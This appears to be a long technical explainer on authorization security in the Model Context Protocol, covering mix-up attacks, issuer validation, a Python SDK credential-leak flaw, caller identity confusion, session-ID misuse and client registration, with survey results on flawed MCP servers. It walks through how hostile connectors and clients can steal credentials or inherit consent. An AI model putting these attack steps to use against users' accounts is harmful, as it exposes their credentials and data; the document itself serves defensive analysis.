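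Finally, the client has to record which authorization server each of its credentials belongs to. Some clients register with an authorization server and receive an identifier and a secret to keep for later sign-ins. If a client stores these under the connector's address and the connector later switches to another authorization server, the client will send the old secret to the new server. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* therefore requires clients to store such credentials under the issuer and forbids reusing them with a different issuer. The risk is smaller for Ana's assistant because its identifier is a public web address.

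### Mix-up attacks

The `iss` check guards against the mix-up attack, in which a client sends one authorization server's code to another. The attack requires that the client use several authorization servers, as Ana's assistant does, and that an attacker control one of them. Using several is normal in MCP, where each connector may have its own (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*).

Suppose Ana signs in to the travel planner, whose operator also runs the authorization server at `https://trips.example`. The client stores that issuer and opens her browser there. The hostile server redirects the browser to login.example, so Ana sees the genuine sign-in page of a service she uses every day. She signs in, and login.example sends a code to the client. The client has recorded trips.example as the issuer for this sign-in, so it sends the code there, and the operator can try to redeem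 it for access to Ana's notes.

The protections from the ordinary sign-in don't stop this. The redirect address is the assistant's own, so login.example accepts it. The `state` value matches because the client did start a sign-in. PKCE fails because the client sends both the verifier and the code to the wrong server. But if login.example adds `iss=https://login.example` to its response, the client compares that value with the `https://trips.example` in its record, finds that they differ, and discards the code without sending it.

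This also explains the third row of the table. In a mix-up, the client has read the attacker's metadata, and the attacker can leave out the line about supporting `iss`. If the client skipped the comparison whenever that line was missing, the attacker could turn the check off. The official explanation for the row is only that some servers start sending `iss` before they update their metadata.

The fourth row leaves a gap because if login.example doesn't send `iss`, the client continues and the attack succeeds. The July 2026 revision recommends that authorization servers send the parameter but doesn't require it, though the maintainers expect to require it in a future revision. Until then, Ana's protection depends on whether the honest server sends `iss`, which neither she nor her assistant controls.

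### The flaw in the Python SDK

In September 2026, the maintainers of the MCP Python SDK disclosed that clients built on it could send a user's credentials to a hostile connector. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) summarizes their advisory and a report by Cycode, the security firm that found the flaw. Affected clients sent the client secret, the authorization code and the PKCE verifier to a token address that the attacker chose. In a test, Cycode exchanged these credentials for a valid token with all the permissions the user had granted the application.

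| Version line | Affected | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 | 1.30.0 |
| 2.x | 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 | 2.2.0 |

The user still saw the genuine login page because an authorization server's metadata lists the sign-in address and the token address separately, and the browser visits only the sign-in address. Hostile metadata can combine the real sign-in address of login.example with a token address elsewhere. The token request goes from one program to another without appearing in the browser, so carefully checking the address bar before typing a password would not have revealed the problem.

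An attacker who writes such metadata still has to put some issuer in it, and a client that makes both issuer comparisons will reject either choice:

| Issuer in the hostile metadata | Compared with the address it came from (RFC 8414) | Compared with `iss` in the sign-in response (RFC 9207) |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own, `https://trips.example` | Match | Mismatch, if login.example sends `iss` |
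| The real one, `https://login.example` | Mismatch | Match |

Version 2.0.0 of the SDK shows why a client needs both. It already checked `iss` in the response, as Zuplo confirmed from the source code, but it was still vulnerable because it compared the metadata's issuer with the expected one only if the connector published protected resource metadata. For older connectors, which don't, the SDK looked for the authorization server's metadata on the connector's own host and accepted any issuer it found there. A hostile connector could therefore list login.example as the issuer. The client recorded that value, so it matched the `iss` that the genuine login.example later sent. The July rules include a warning that the check provides no protection if the expected issuer came from an unvalidated source.

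Version 2.2.0 closed the older route by rejecting metadata found on a connector's host unless its issuer is that host. Version 1.30.0 added the issuer comparison to the 1.x line and began storing registrations by issuer. Both versions also stop the sign-in if a server error makes the protected resource metadata unavailable. Earlier versions fell back on the older route in that case, so a hostile connector could force the fallback by returning an error.

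The flaw's severity score is 7.5 out of 10 for clients that run without a person present and 6.5 for interactive ones, where someone has to start the sign-in. A client was at risk only if it used the SDK's sign-in code over HTTP, held credentials for a real login service and could reach a connector outside its operator's control. The flaw did not affect local connectors or servers built with the SDK. Operators who may have connected to a hostile server should revoke existing tokens and replace the client secret, which otherwise keeps working. Everyone who upgrades should also delete stored registrations once, because the old ones have no issuer attached.

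The missing issuer comparison was publicly known well before the fix. In early 2026, Belt's *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass* identified it in the same SDK and described the same trick with the genuine login page. Anthropic, which then handled such reports for MCP, confirmed that the attack would work but closed the report as a duplicate of a public proposal to make the `iss` check mandatory. Belt's evidence was weaker than Cycode's because his demonstration captured the credentials without redeeming them at a real login service, and the captured secret was one that the attacker's own server had just issued to the client.

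Belt listed two other missing checks, but neither works as a general rule. He wanted the sign-in and token addresses to share a host with the issuer. Google's login service would fail that test, because its issuer is at accounts.google.com and its token address is at oauth2.googleapis.com. He also faulted the SDK for not checking that the authorization server is related to the connector, but MCP allows an unrelated company to run the authorization server. Of the checks he listed, only the issuer comparison was already required by a published standard. The July 2026 revision partly met Belt's request to make RFC 9207 mandatory, since clients must now check `iss` if they receive it.

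### When the evidence comes from the connector

Upgrading the SDK did not protect every client. For two of its sign-in components, both meant for programs that run unattended, "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=", according to the advisory. The two issuer comparisons don't fully protect such programs. For example, a nightly job that reads Ana's team notes with its own identifier and secret opens no browser, so it gets no sign-in response and no `iss` to check. A hostile connector can then direct the job to an authorization server that the attacker runs under the server's true name, with consistent metadata. The resource and issuer both match, so the job sends its secret to the attacker.

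Model Context Protocol's *OAuth clients*, the SDK's own guide, showed how easily this arises. Its example of an unattended client contained the connector's address, an identifier and a secret, but nothing about the authorization server that had issued them. The new option supplies the missing fact:

```python
ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider(
    server_url="https://notes.example/mcp",
    storage=token_storage,
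    client_id="nightly-report",
    client_secret=secret,
    issuer="https://login.example",
)
```

With this setting, the client builds a token request only from metadata whose issuer is exactly that string, and it stops if the connector points to any other issuer. Model Context Protocol's *client_credentials* reference page says the setting will become mandatory in version 3.0. Until then, omitting it produces only a warning, which Python hides by default in the 1.x releases of the package.

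Some unattended clients prove their identity with a short signed statement instead of a secret. The statement's audience must be the issuer of the authorization server that will receive it, so login.example should reject a statement addressed to `https://trips.example`. The SDK also lets a program reuse a ready-made statement regardless of the audience, which removes that protection. These clients need the issuer setting as well.

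By contrast, nobody can configure issuers in advance for Ana's assistant, because she adds connectors that its makers have never heard of. The assistant's comparisons are informative when the connector controls at most one of the two values. The address that the client contacted comes from Ana's settings, so a mismatch with `resource` is a real warning. A match is weaker evidence, since any connector can state its own address correctly. The connector can't change the metadata at login.example unless its operator also controls that domain, and login.example itself supplies the `iss` in its response.

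The agent, by contrast, has nothing against which to check the connector's choice of authorization server. RFC 9728 partly remedies this with an optional field in which an authorization server can list the connectors it works with. If login.example lists `https://notes.example/mcp`, the two parties have confirmed each other. But a server may leave connectors off its list, so a missing connector is not a sign of fraud.

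A hostile connector can also pass every comparison by naming its own authorization server as the issuer. Suppose trips.example does this and sends Ana to its own sign-in page. The client will accept the resulting token, but the token gives no access to anything at login.example. The danger is that the page imitates login.example and Ana types her password into it. Her best defence is a password manager, which fills in a password only on the domain where she saved it.

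Or trips.example may truthfully list login.example as its authorization server, if that service accepts outside connectors. Ana then sees the genuine page, the code goes to the genuine server, and the client has correctly identified both the connector and the server. The token's audience determines whether trips.example could also use the token it receives to open her notes.

A client needs an issuer configured in advance if it holds a secret or a signing key before it first contacts the connector, because otherwise the connector determines where the client sends that credential. Configuring the issuer in advance also suits a company whose internal connectors all use one login service, even when employees sign in by hand, since any other issuer is an error or an attack. For an assistant like Ana's, the nearest substitute is to record the issuer from the first successful sign-in. If the notes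 connector later lists a different one, the host should tell Ana before it opens a new sign-in page.

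## Identifying the caller: user, application and agent

Ana's client chose the connector's address and could check who answered there, but the connector can receive requests from anyone who knows `https://notes.example/mcp`. When a call to `search_notes` arrives, the connector has to determine whose notes to search. The request contains several clues about its sender that are easy to confuse.

### What a request reveals about its sender

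| Identity | Where the connector finds it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| User | `iss` and `sub` in the token | The issuer's signature |
| Client application | `client_id` in the token | The issuer's signature |
| Application's name | `clientInfo` in the request | Nothing, because the sender fills it in |
| Running agent | Usually nowhere | Nothing |
| Session | A session ID, in MCP revisions before July 2026 | Possession of the ID |
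| Network address | The connection | The network's routing |

The connector identifies Ana by the issuer `https://login.example` and the subject `user-4821` together. It needs both values because an issuer guarantees only that a subject is unique among its own users. If the connector also accepts sign-ins from a second login service, that service may have a `user-4821` too. A connector that filed notes under the subject alone would show this other person Ana's notes.

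Ana's colleague Ben uses the same assistant, so his token has the same `client_id` as hers and only the subject distinguishes the two users. The signature shows that login.example accepted this `client_id`, but how much login.example has verified about the application depends on how the application registered.

Since a bearer token works for whoever holds it, a valid one doesn't prove that Ana's assistant sent the request. Model Context Protocol warns that attackers may steal tokens from the client's storage or a connector's log. The connector can't detect the theft from the token, so authorization servers should issue short-lived tokens.

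The self-declared name in `clientInfo` is much weaker evidence. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, it is meant for display, logging and debugging, and clients may leave it out. Connectors should not base security decisions on it. To admit only approved applications, the notes company's connector has to compare the `client_id` in the token with its list.

The running agent, or actor, is harder still to identify. Ana may have three conversations open, and in one of them the assistant may have started a second agent to plan a trip. All of them use the token that her client holds, so they reach the connector as a single caller. Some authorization servers can name the actor in an `act` field when they exchange one token for another, but ordinary access tokens lack this field. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* (2026), a post by a network-security vendor, points out that the MCP specification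 still doesn't cover agent identity and leaves it to operators. An operator who needs to tell agents apart can register each one as a separate client, but then the user has to consent to each.

The network address shows only which machine opened the connection. If Ana's assistant runs in its maker's data centre, all its users' requests may come from the same few addresses. A company can limit the possible callers by admitting only addresses on its own network, but every program on that network will pass that check.

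### When one person's sign-in serves everyone

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies connectors that fail to make these distinctions. It uses the term "caller identity confusion" for the flaw in which a connector gains authorization through one caller and then applies it to others, because it never tied the authorization to the caller. An attacker can exploit this by sending the connector a tool call after a legitimate user has signed in, without stealing a credential or controlling the connector.

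They describe three patterns, which would look roughly like this in the notes connector:

```python
# No authorization
def search_notes(request):
    return files.search(request.q, credential=CONNECTOR_KEY)

# Authorized once, cached for everyone
def search_notes(request):
    if cache.credential is None:
        cache.credential = sign_in_first_caller()
    return files.search(request.q, credential=cache.credential)

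# Bound to the caller
def search_notes(request):
    token = verify(request.headers["Authorization"])
    user = (token["iss"], token["sub"])
    return files.search(request.q, credential=credentials[user])
```

Suppose Ana signs in and searches for "Lisbon". Five minutes later a stranger's agent sends the same call without a token, and then Ben's agent sends it with Ben's valid token.

| Pattern | Ana's assistant | Stranger's agent, no token | Ben's agent, Ben's token |
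|---|---|---|---|
| No authorization | Matches from every note the connector's key opens | The same | The same |
| Cached for everyone | Ana's notes | Ana's notes | Ana's notes |
| Bound to the caller | Ana's notes | Refusal (401) | Ben's notes |

The cached version is the easiest to miss in a review because it contains a real sign-in. The code checks only whether somebody has signed in, so after Ana does, an ordinary request from Ben returns her notes. A developer who tests it alone will see correct results every time.

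The third pattern is only as precise as the identity it uses. Huang and colleagues describe it as requiring new authorization whenever a new agent or source calls, but a token lets the connector distinguish only users and applications, not agents within one application. If Ana's assistant started the second agent, that agent uses her token, and even the third version returns her notes. It should return them if she wanted the search, but the connector cannot determine whether she did.

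### How common the mistake is

Huang and colleagues collected 6,137 open-source servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript and analysed them with a program called MCPAuthChecker. The program first finds each tool's entry point, where a tool call starts running code. Developers register tools in many ways, so the program uses CodeQL, which queries source code like a database, to recognise seven styles of registration.

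The program then follows the code from each entry point to any sensitive operation, such as running a system command, opening a file or contacting a network service. It looks for authorization on each path and records whether it happens at startup or on each call, and whether the code ties it to the caller. If the code contains authorization but its effect is unclear, the program starts the server and calls the tool. If the operation succeeds without a refusal or a request to sign in, the program concludes that the tool is open under the existing authorization.

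Authorization was insecure in 2,846 servers (46.4%). Even among the 66 classified servers popular enough to have more than 1,000 GitHub stars, only 23 were secure.

The totals need some care. The study's breakdown by category sorts insecure servers into three classes:

| Class | Servers |
|---|---|
| No authorization checks | 1,279 |
| Authorization once, then cached | 242 |
| Checks while running, but based on stored state or applied only partially | 1,639 |
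| Secure | 2,554 |

The three insecure classes add up to 3,160 and the whole table to 5,714, so neither total matches the headline. The percentages beside these counts imply a base of 5,400 servers, the sum of 2,554 and 2,846. Most likely, some servers fall into two classes because their tools differ, and 737 of the collected servers received no classification. If so, 46.4% of the collected servers are insecure, or 52.7% of those classified.

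The plainest form of caller identity confusion, authorizing once and caching the result, is the rarest in the breakdown, with only 242 servers. The largest class, servers with partial checks, is the vaguest, because incomplete checking could leave a connector unprotected or do no practical harm. The servers with no authorization have no earlier sign-in for a second caller to reuse, though some of them expose a powerful credential or the machine itself. A connector that looks up public weather forecasts needs no sign-in, but it could count as insecure because it makes network requests, which the program treats as sensitive.

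The researchers checked the program by hand on 100 projects, half in Python and half in JavaScript or TypeScript:

| Step | Found, Python | Found, JS/TS | False positives, Python | False positives, JS/TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tools | 94.1% | 100% | 7.4% | 8.0% |
| Detecting authorization | 92.3% | 90.1% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Detecting what a tool can do | 94.0% | 96.0% | 9.0% | 8.0% |

If the second row measures how often the program finds authorization code that exists, the program misses such code in 8% to 10% of cases and may label a protected tool as unprotected. The live tests wouldn't correct that error, because the program runs them only on tools in which it has already found authorization code.

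The live tests also have a limitation. All the calls go through one proxy, and a success shows only that the connector did not ask for a new sign-in. A correct connector would not ask for one either if the proxy's requests included a valid token. A test with two users, each with their own token, would show more directly whether one can use the other's authorization.

A smaller part of the study gives more convincing evidence of actual danger. Among 87 MCP-related projects with more than 1,000 stars each, the researchers found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely. Developers of two of them replied that others had already reported similar flaws, a third project had fixed the problem in its latest release, and the other five were still going through disclosure. The resulting rate of about 9% is far below 46.4%, but it counts only one severe consequence.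 The larger figure is best read as the share of open-source projects with questionable authorization code. Most of the projects studied were obscure, and 85% of the collected servers had 50 stars or fewer.

### One privileged login for Slack and AWS

Caching a credential does the most damage when it belongs to an organisation. Huang and colleagues describe two kinds of connector, one for Slack and one for AWS cost reports. Each signs in once at startup with a highly privileged credential and then uses that credential for every call without checking who is calling.

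Anyone who can reach the Slack connector can read and post messages through its account, and anyone who can reach the cloud usage connector can query the company's usage. Slack's access rules don't prevent this, because the requests carry a valid token for a known account. A stranger's message would appear in Slack's logs under the connector's account, so an investigator would need the connector's own logs, if it kept any, to learn more.

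The evidence comes from code review and tests on the researchers' own machines, with no real intrusion reported. A connector of this kind could be safe behind a gateway that checks callers, but the connector itself uses the shared credential without checking who made the call. It can keep a single Slack login if it first verifies the caller's token and then decides whether that user may read the channel in question.

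### A session ID accepted from the wrong user

A connector can check every token and still serve the wrong person, as a flaw in the MCP Python SDK shows. The flaw involved the session IDs that MCP used before July 2026, which clients sent alongside their tokens.

Connectors built with the SDK checked each token but then looked up the session by its ID alone, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities. The connectors never checked whether the token belonged to the user and application that had opened the session. If Ben sent his own valid token with Ana's session ID, the connector handled his request as part of her session.

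Where the result went depended on the transport, the method by which messages travel. The newer transport, Streamable HTTP, returned it to Ben. The older one, which uses Server-Sent Events, sent it to Ana's client, so Ben could act in her session but couldn't read the result.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026), the flaw's record in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, gives it a severity of 7.1 out of 10 and classifies it as authorization bypass through a user-controlled key. This category covers programs that let a value supplied by the caller determine whose data they use. Session IDs were random, so an attacker had to find one in a log or in network traffic to exploit the flaw. As of 16 July 2026, the record listed no known exploitation.

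| Connector | Affected |
|---|---|
| Server-Sent Events, with token checks | Every version before 1.27.2 |
| Streamable HTTP with sessions, with token checks | 1.8.0 up to 1.27.1 |
| Streamable HTTP without sessions | No |
| Local connector over stdio | No |
| No authentication | No |

The last row doesn't mean that connectors without authentication are safer. They have no separation between callers for the flaw to break.

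Version 1.27.2 records the client ID, issuer and subject of the caller who opened each session. If a different caller presents the session ID, the connector returns the same 404 error as for a session that doesn't exist, so the caller doesn't learn that the ID is real. But the SDK leaves token checking to a component called a verifier, which the developer may write, and it compares issuer and subject only if the verifier supplies them. If the notes connector's verifier passes on only the client ID, the connector can't distinguish Ana from Ben, because they use the same assistant. OSV therefore advises operators whose users share a client application to make sure that the verifier includes the subject.

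### Requests that stand alone

The Model Context Protocol no longer has sessions, and its rules do not allow a connector to use earlier requests on the same connection to identify the client. The connector must verify the token and identify the user again on every request.

Removing sessions closes the route behind CVE-2026-52869 and makes some forms of caching fail visibly. An operator can now run several copies of a connector and send each request to any of them. If one copy keeps "Ana has signed in" in its memory, the others won't have that record, and the developer will soon notice. But storing it in a shared database would bring the mistake back. Removing sessions also doesn't fix the problem of a single privileged login, because a Slack credential that every copy loads at startup works as it did before.

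The handles that replaced sessions bring the problem back in another form. If the notes connector lets Ana build up an export over several calls, it gives her a handle such as `export-7f3a`, and anyone who obtains the handle can send it. Model Context Protocol recommends random handles that expire, and storage under a combined key:

`<user_id>:<handle>`

The user ID must come from the verified token. If Ben sends Ana's handle, the connector looks for `ben:export-7f3a` and finds nothing. A connector that accepts several issuers must also include the issuer in this key, for the same reason as when it files notes.

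When a tool pauses to ask the user a question, the connector can give the client a block of data, called `requestState`, to return with the answer. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a guide for users of the TypeScript SDK, treats this block as untrusted input. It recommends that the connector protect the block with a keyed hash that covers the user, the original request and an expiry time. If the hash didn't cover the user, the connector could accept from Ben a block it had issued to Ana. The hash lets the connector detect changes but doesn't hide the contents, so the block shouldn't contain secrets.

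The revision also lets connectors mark some responses as cacheable, and a mistake there can give one caller another's data before the request reaches the connector. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists a `cacheScope` field that controls whether shared intermediaries may keep a response. If the notes connector marks the contents of one of Ana's notes as `public`, a company gateway may store the note and give it to Ben when he requests the same address. The connector has to mark any response that depends on the caller as `private`.

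Sessions will also remain in use for some time. Hand-built clients and servers that use the new TypeScript SDK stay on the 2025 protocol unless the developer opts in, and a connector with sessions can keep serving older clients alongside the new version. Operators of such connectors still need the session check. On the 1.x line of the Python SDK, the check is in version 1.30.0, which fixed the credential leak.

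The fix that Huang and colleagues suggest shows how easily code can end up relying on a declared name. Their sample code reads a token and client ID from a file and compares that ID with a client name passed in as an argument. If that name comes from the caller, as `clientInfo` does, anyone who knows the ID can supply it, and client IDs aren't secret. The code needs to verify a token sent with the request and take the identity from that. It also creates a session during the opening exchange and ties later calls to it, so it doesn't fit the new protocol.

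### Connectors on the user's own machine

Many connectors run on one person's computer, and their developers can reasonably argue that a single-user program has no callers to tell apart. This is mostly true of connectors that use stdio. The host starts the connector and controls its input and output, so other programs have no ordinary way to send it a call.

One user may have several agents. The Model Context Protocol specification allows a host to mix requests from unrelated conversations in one process, and a connector must not assume that they belong together. For example, a local notes connector might remember the last notebook opened. If one of Ana's agents opens her private journal and another, working on a shared report, then asks to add a paragraph to the current notebook, the paragraph goes into her journal. A token check wouldn't prevent this, since both agents act for Ana, so the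 connector has to require the notebook's name with each call.

The objection is much weaker for a local connector that listens over HTTP. Any program on the machine can try to connect to it, including other users' programs, and so can a web page. According to GitLab, in 2025 the Python SDK left protection against DNS rebinding off by default. In this attack, a malicious website gets the user's browser to treat the local connector as part of the site. The protection checks the request headers that name the host and the page's origin. In 2026 the SDK's maintainers reported that an older transport, WebSocket, lacked the same check.

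The Model Context Protocol advises developers of local connectors to use stdio, or otherwise to require a token or use a local socket with restricted access. A token keeps out web pages and other users' programs. It does little against malicious software running with Ana's own rights, which can usually read the token from the settings file. The developer has to rely on the operating system to counter that threat, for instance by running the connector in a sandbox.

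The assumption of a single user can also become false without any change to the code. A developer writes a connector for personal use, and months later someone moves it to a shared server or changes its listening address so that a colleague can use it too. A connector listening on `127.0.0.1` accepts connections only from the same machine, while one listening on `0.0.0.0` accepts them on every network the machine has joined. The identity company Auth0 therefore recommends that local connectors listen only on `127.0.0.1` and authenticate every connection.

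If the connector has no caller check, that setting gives every caller the owner's access. A developer can guard against this with a few lines of code that stop the connector from starting on any address other than `127.0.0.1` unless it can verify tokens.

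## How client applications are registered and how users consent

The notes connector can compare the `client_id` in a token with a list of approved applications, but this check is only as reliable as the process by which login.example accepted that `client_id`. Before login.example shows Ana a consent page, it needs the application's name to print on the page and a redirect address to send the code to. If an attacker supplies both, Ana sees a familiar name and approves, and the code goes to the attacker. Exact matching of redirect addresses doesn't prevent this, because the attacker registered the address in the request.

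Under the July 2026 rules of the Model Context Protocol, a client can use an identifier it registered in advance, the address of a metadata document, or an identifier from dynamic registration. A client that supports all of these should try them in that order, and ask the user to enter an identifier if none works.

### Registration in advance

To register an application, its developer fills in a form at the authorization server and receives a `client_id`, sometimes with a secret. Google's form, for example, asks for a company name, a domain, contact details and links to a privacy policy and terms of service, according to *Weaponize the MCP* by the blogger hi120ki.

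A `client_id` from this process shows that the operator of login.example had some dealings with the developer and recorded the developer's redirect addresses. Anyone can copy the `client_id` because it travels through the browser, so it doesn't show that the program sending it is the developer's. An application that runs on its maker's servers can give stronger evidence of its identity by sending its secret when it redeems the code. A desktop application can't, because every downloaded copy would contain the same secret.

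The main obstacle to registering assistants in advance is the number of registrations. Twenty assistants and a thousand login services would need up to 20,000, and an assistant released today can't have registered with a login service that opens next month. According to *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025), the common case in MCP is that a user finds a connector whose operator and the assistant's developer have never heard of each other.

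### Dynamic registration

Dynamic registration automates the form. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Registration*, set out the method, which is also RFC 7591. The client sends the authorization server a short message and gets back a `client_id`:

```http
POST /register HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example
Content-Type: application/json

{"client_name": "Example Assistant",
 "redirect_uris": ["https://assistant.example/callback"]}
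```

The standard also allows a software statement, which is a signed set of such facts. A server that lets strangers register without one relies on their unverified claims about the name and the address. The resulting `client_id` proves only that somebody sent this message to login.example.

Dynamic registration is also awkward to run. In a 2025 post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers explained that each installation registers separately, so the same assistant on two of Ana's computers would have two identifiers. An administrator may find hundreds of records for one application. The registration address has to accept requests from anyone and store each one in a database, so an attacker can flood it. hi120ki points out that disabling a fraudulent client achieves little because its owner can quickly register another.

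The Model Context Protocol's maintainers deprecated dynamic registration in the July 2026 revision. According to the protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the earliest they could remove it is in the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, and they may keep it longer.

### Client ID metadata documents

With a client ID metadata document, the authorization server fetches the client's details from the client's own website. The maker of Ana's assistant publishes this document:

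```json
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Example Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": [
    "https://assistant.example/callback",
    "http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"
  ],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
}
```

When login.example receives a sign-in request with this `client_id`, it fetches the document. It must check that the `client_id` inside is identical to the address it fetched, that the required fields are present, and that the redirect address in the request is listed in the document. An attacker who sends the assistant's `client_id` with a different web address as the redirect address fails the last check unless they can edit the document on assistant.example.

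The document therefore proves that whoever controls assistant.example chose this name and these redirect addresses, but not that the domain's owner is honest. Someone else can buy `assistant-login.example`, publish a document with the same `client_name`, and pass every check. The name on the consent page is still only the client's claim, so Ana needs to see a hostname next to it. The Model Context Protocol's rules for these documents require authorization servers to clearly display the redirect address's hostname.

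An operator can allow or block a domain, unlike a dynamically registered identifier, and one document serves every installation and every authorization server. But the assistant's maker has to run a website, and login.example has to fetch a document from an address that a stranger chose. A malicious client could choose an address inside login.example's own network. Carleton and Parecki advise authorization servers to validate the address, limit the response size, and fetch the document only after the user has signed in.

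The underlying specification is unfinished. The version published in November, *CIMD* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), was still an Internet-Draft, a working document. Uptake was also slow at first. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth*, written when the November 2025 revision of MCP was the latest, reports support in only 3 of 78 MCP authorization servers.

### Which program is listening on localhost

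The second redirect address in the assistant's document, `http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback`, is for its desktop version. It refers to the user's own machine (localhost), so the browser delivers the code to whatever program is listening on port 3000 there. The document shows that the assistant's maker approved this address, but the maker has no control over which program is using that port on Ben's computer.

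If a hostile program on Ben's computer uses the assistant's `client_id` and listens on that port, login.example finds the assistant's real document and shows Ben the assistant's name. PKCE doesn't help, because the hostile program started the sign-in itself. Showing Ben the redirect address doesn't help either, because both programs use the same one.

None of the three kinds of registration lets the authorization server see which program is behind a registered address. Carleton and Parecki say their proposal carries the same risk as dynamic registration in this respect. Authorization servers should show an extra warning for clients whose redirect addresses are all on localhost.

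The Model Context Protocol maintainers suggested a stronger remedy in 2025, a short-lived software statement. The assistant's maker signs the user in through its own service, which then issues a signed statement for the application to present to login.example. A hostile program would have to get past the maker's sign-in or, as Carleton and Parecki concede, relay its requests to the maker's signing service. The maintainers also want operating systems to confirm the identity of the program making the request, but describe that as future work.

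The attacker first has to get a malicious program onto Ben's computer. An attack that needs only a link and a careless click is much easier, so operators should address it first.

### Nine flaws in 119 servers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, measured how well authorization servers guard against such attacks. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, search engines that index machines on the public internet, and sent each one an MCP handshake, which left 7,973 live servers. They checked a random sample of 100 by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

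| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The researchers checked a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations, so the 40.55% does not measure exposed private data. One was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could have read more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

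For closer testing they needed servers that a new client could join without paperwork, so they kept only those that advertised dynamic registration.

| Step | Servers left |
|---|---|
| Used OAuth | 2,428 |
| Advertised a registration address | 1,118 |
| Minus 387 duplicates | 731 |
| Minus 32 that required no authentication after all | 699 |
| Minus 573 that the researchers could not test | 126 |
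| Minus 7 that returned a result without any user interaction | 119 |

Of the 573 untestable servers, 316 were behind company access controls, 207 failed to connect or run, and 50 did not support registration despite advertising it. The final 119 make up 4.9% of the OAuth servers. All of them offer dynamic registration because the researchers selected for it, so the results are weak evidence about the 1,310 OAuth servers that didn't advertise it. Servers behind firewalls or content delivery networks may be missing from the search engines.

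The researchers signed in to each server from VS Code and recorded the traffic. Their program grouped the messages into complete sign-ins, flagged suspicious ones, and sent altered requests to see whether the server would accept them. They then checked every alert by hand, using their own accounts and accessing no one else's data. They confirmed 325 of the 379 alerts.

| Flaw | Missing check | Servers | Share |
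|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious registration | The server accepts any redirect address from an anonymous client | 114 | 95.8% |
| PKCE downgrade | The server accepts a sign-in without a code challenge, or with an unhashed one | 81 | 68.1% |
| Consent page bypass | The server doesn't show the user where it will send the result | 72 | 60.5% |
| Open redirect | The server doesn't strictly compare the redirect address with the registered one | 28 | 23.5% |
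| Blind client trust | The server accepts a `client_id` that nobody registered | 12 | 10.1% |
| Layer inconsistency | The connector requires PKCE from clients but omits it in its own sign-in at a downstream service | 12 | 10.1% |
| Nested context pollution | The connector puts the client's redirect address inside `state` and doesn't detect changes to it | 7 | 5.9% |
| Code replay | The server accepts an authorization code more than once | 6 | 5.0% |
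| Weak state | `state` is missing, fixed or predictable | 3 | 2.5% |

These counts add up to 335, ten more than the confirmed total, and Zhou and colleagues don't explain the difference. It is too small to affect the overall findings.

Every server had at least one flaw, but that finding depends almost entirely on the first row, because all but five servers had the registration flaw. Accepting unfamiliar redirect addresses is close to the purpose of open registration, since a new web-based assistant has to register an address the server has never seen. An attacker who registers a client gains access only if the user approves it or the server skips the approval step.

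The consent page figure is therefore more worrying. On 72 servers, the user could not see where the result would go. At most five of those can be free of the registration flaw, so at least 67 servers, or 56%, let a stranger register any destination and did not show it to the user.

The PKCE figure is less alarming than it looks because MCP clients have to use PKCE anyway. In CVE-2025-69898, one of the study's cases, a server accepted a substituted redirect address and a sign-in without PKCE. The stolen code was then enough to obtain a token, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the missing PKCE. But an attacker who writes the sign-in link can include their own code challenge, as hi120ki notes about a similar attack. Stopping this attack would have required comparing the redirect address with the registered one, even if the server had required PKCE. Servers should still require PKCE because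 it protects users whose client would otherwise omit it.

The study's findings received nine identifiers in public vulnerability catalogues, seven of them for the registration flaw. None of the study's nine flaw types concerns a token's audience. The researchers tested how servers register clients, run the sign-in and redeem codes, but not whether a connector accepts a token meant for a different service.

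### How a hostile client inherits consent

Of the 119 servers, 81 send the user to another company's login. The most serious consent failure occurs in this setup, and it comes from a workaround for missing dynamic registration support. Obsidian Security tested 660 authorization servers and found that only 27 offered dynamic registration. Many operators therefore have the connector register MCP clients itself and act as their authorization server, but the connector appears at the other company's login as a single application with one fixed `client_id`.

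Suppose the notes connector worked this way and used the fixed identifier `notes-connector` at the login page of files.example. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists four conditions that together make this dangerous:

- The connector uses one fixed `client_id` at the downstream login.
- Clients can register themselves with the connector.
- The downstream login remembers the user's consent, typically in a browser cookie.
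- The connector doesn't ask the user about each client before sending them on.

Ana approves `notes-connector` once, and files.example stores her consent. Months later she opens a sign-in link from a hostile client that has registered with the connector. The login page at files.example receives the connector's identifier, which she has already approved, so it doesn't ask for consent again. The connector then issues its own authorization code and sends it to the hostile client's redirect address. Her consent to the connector therefore applies to every client that connects through it.

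FastMCP, a Python framework for building connectors, had this flaw in a setup that its documentation described. The setup used Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, which doesn't support dynamic registration and asked for consent only the first time. GitHub's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025) rates the flaw as high severity and lists version 2.13.0 as the fix.

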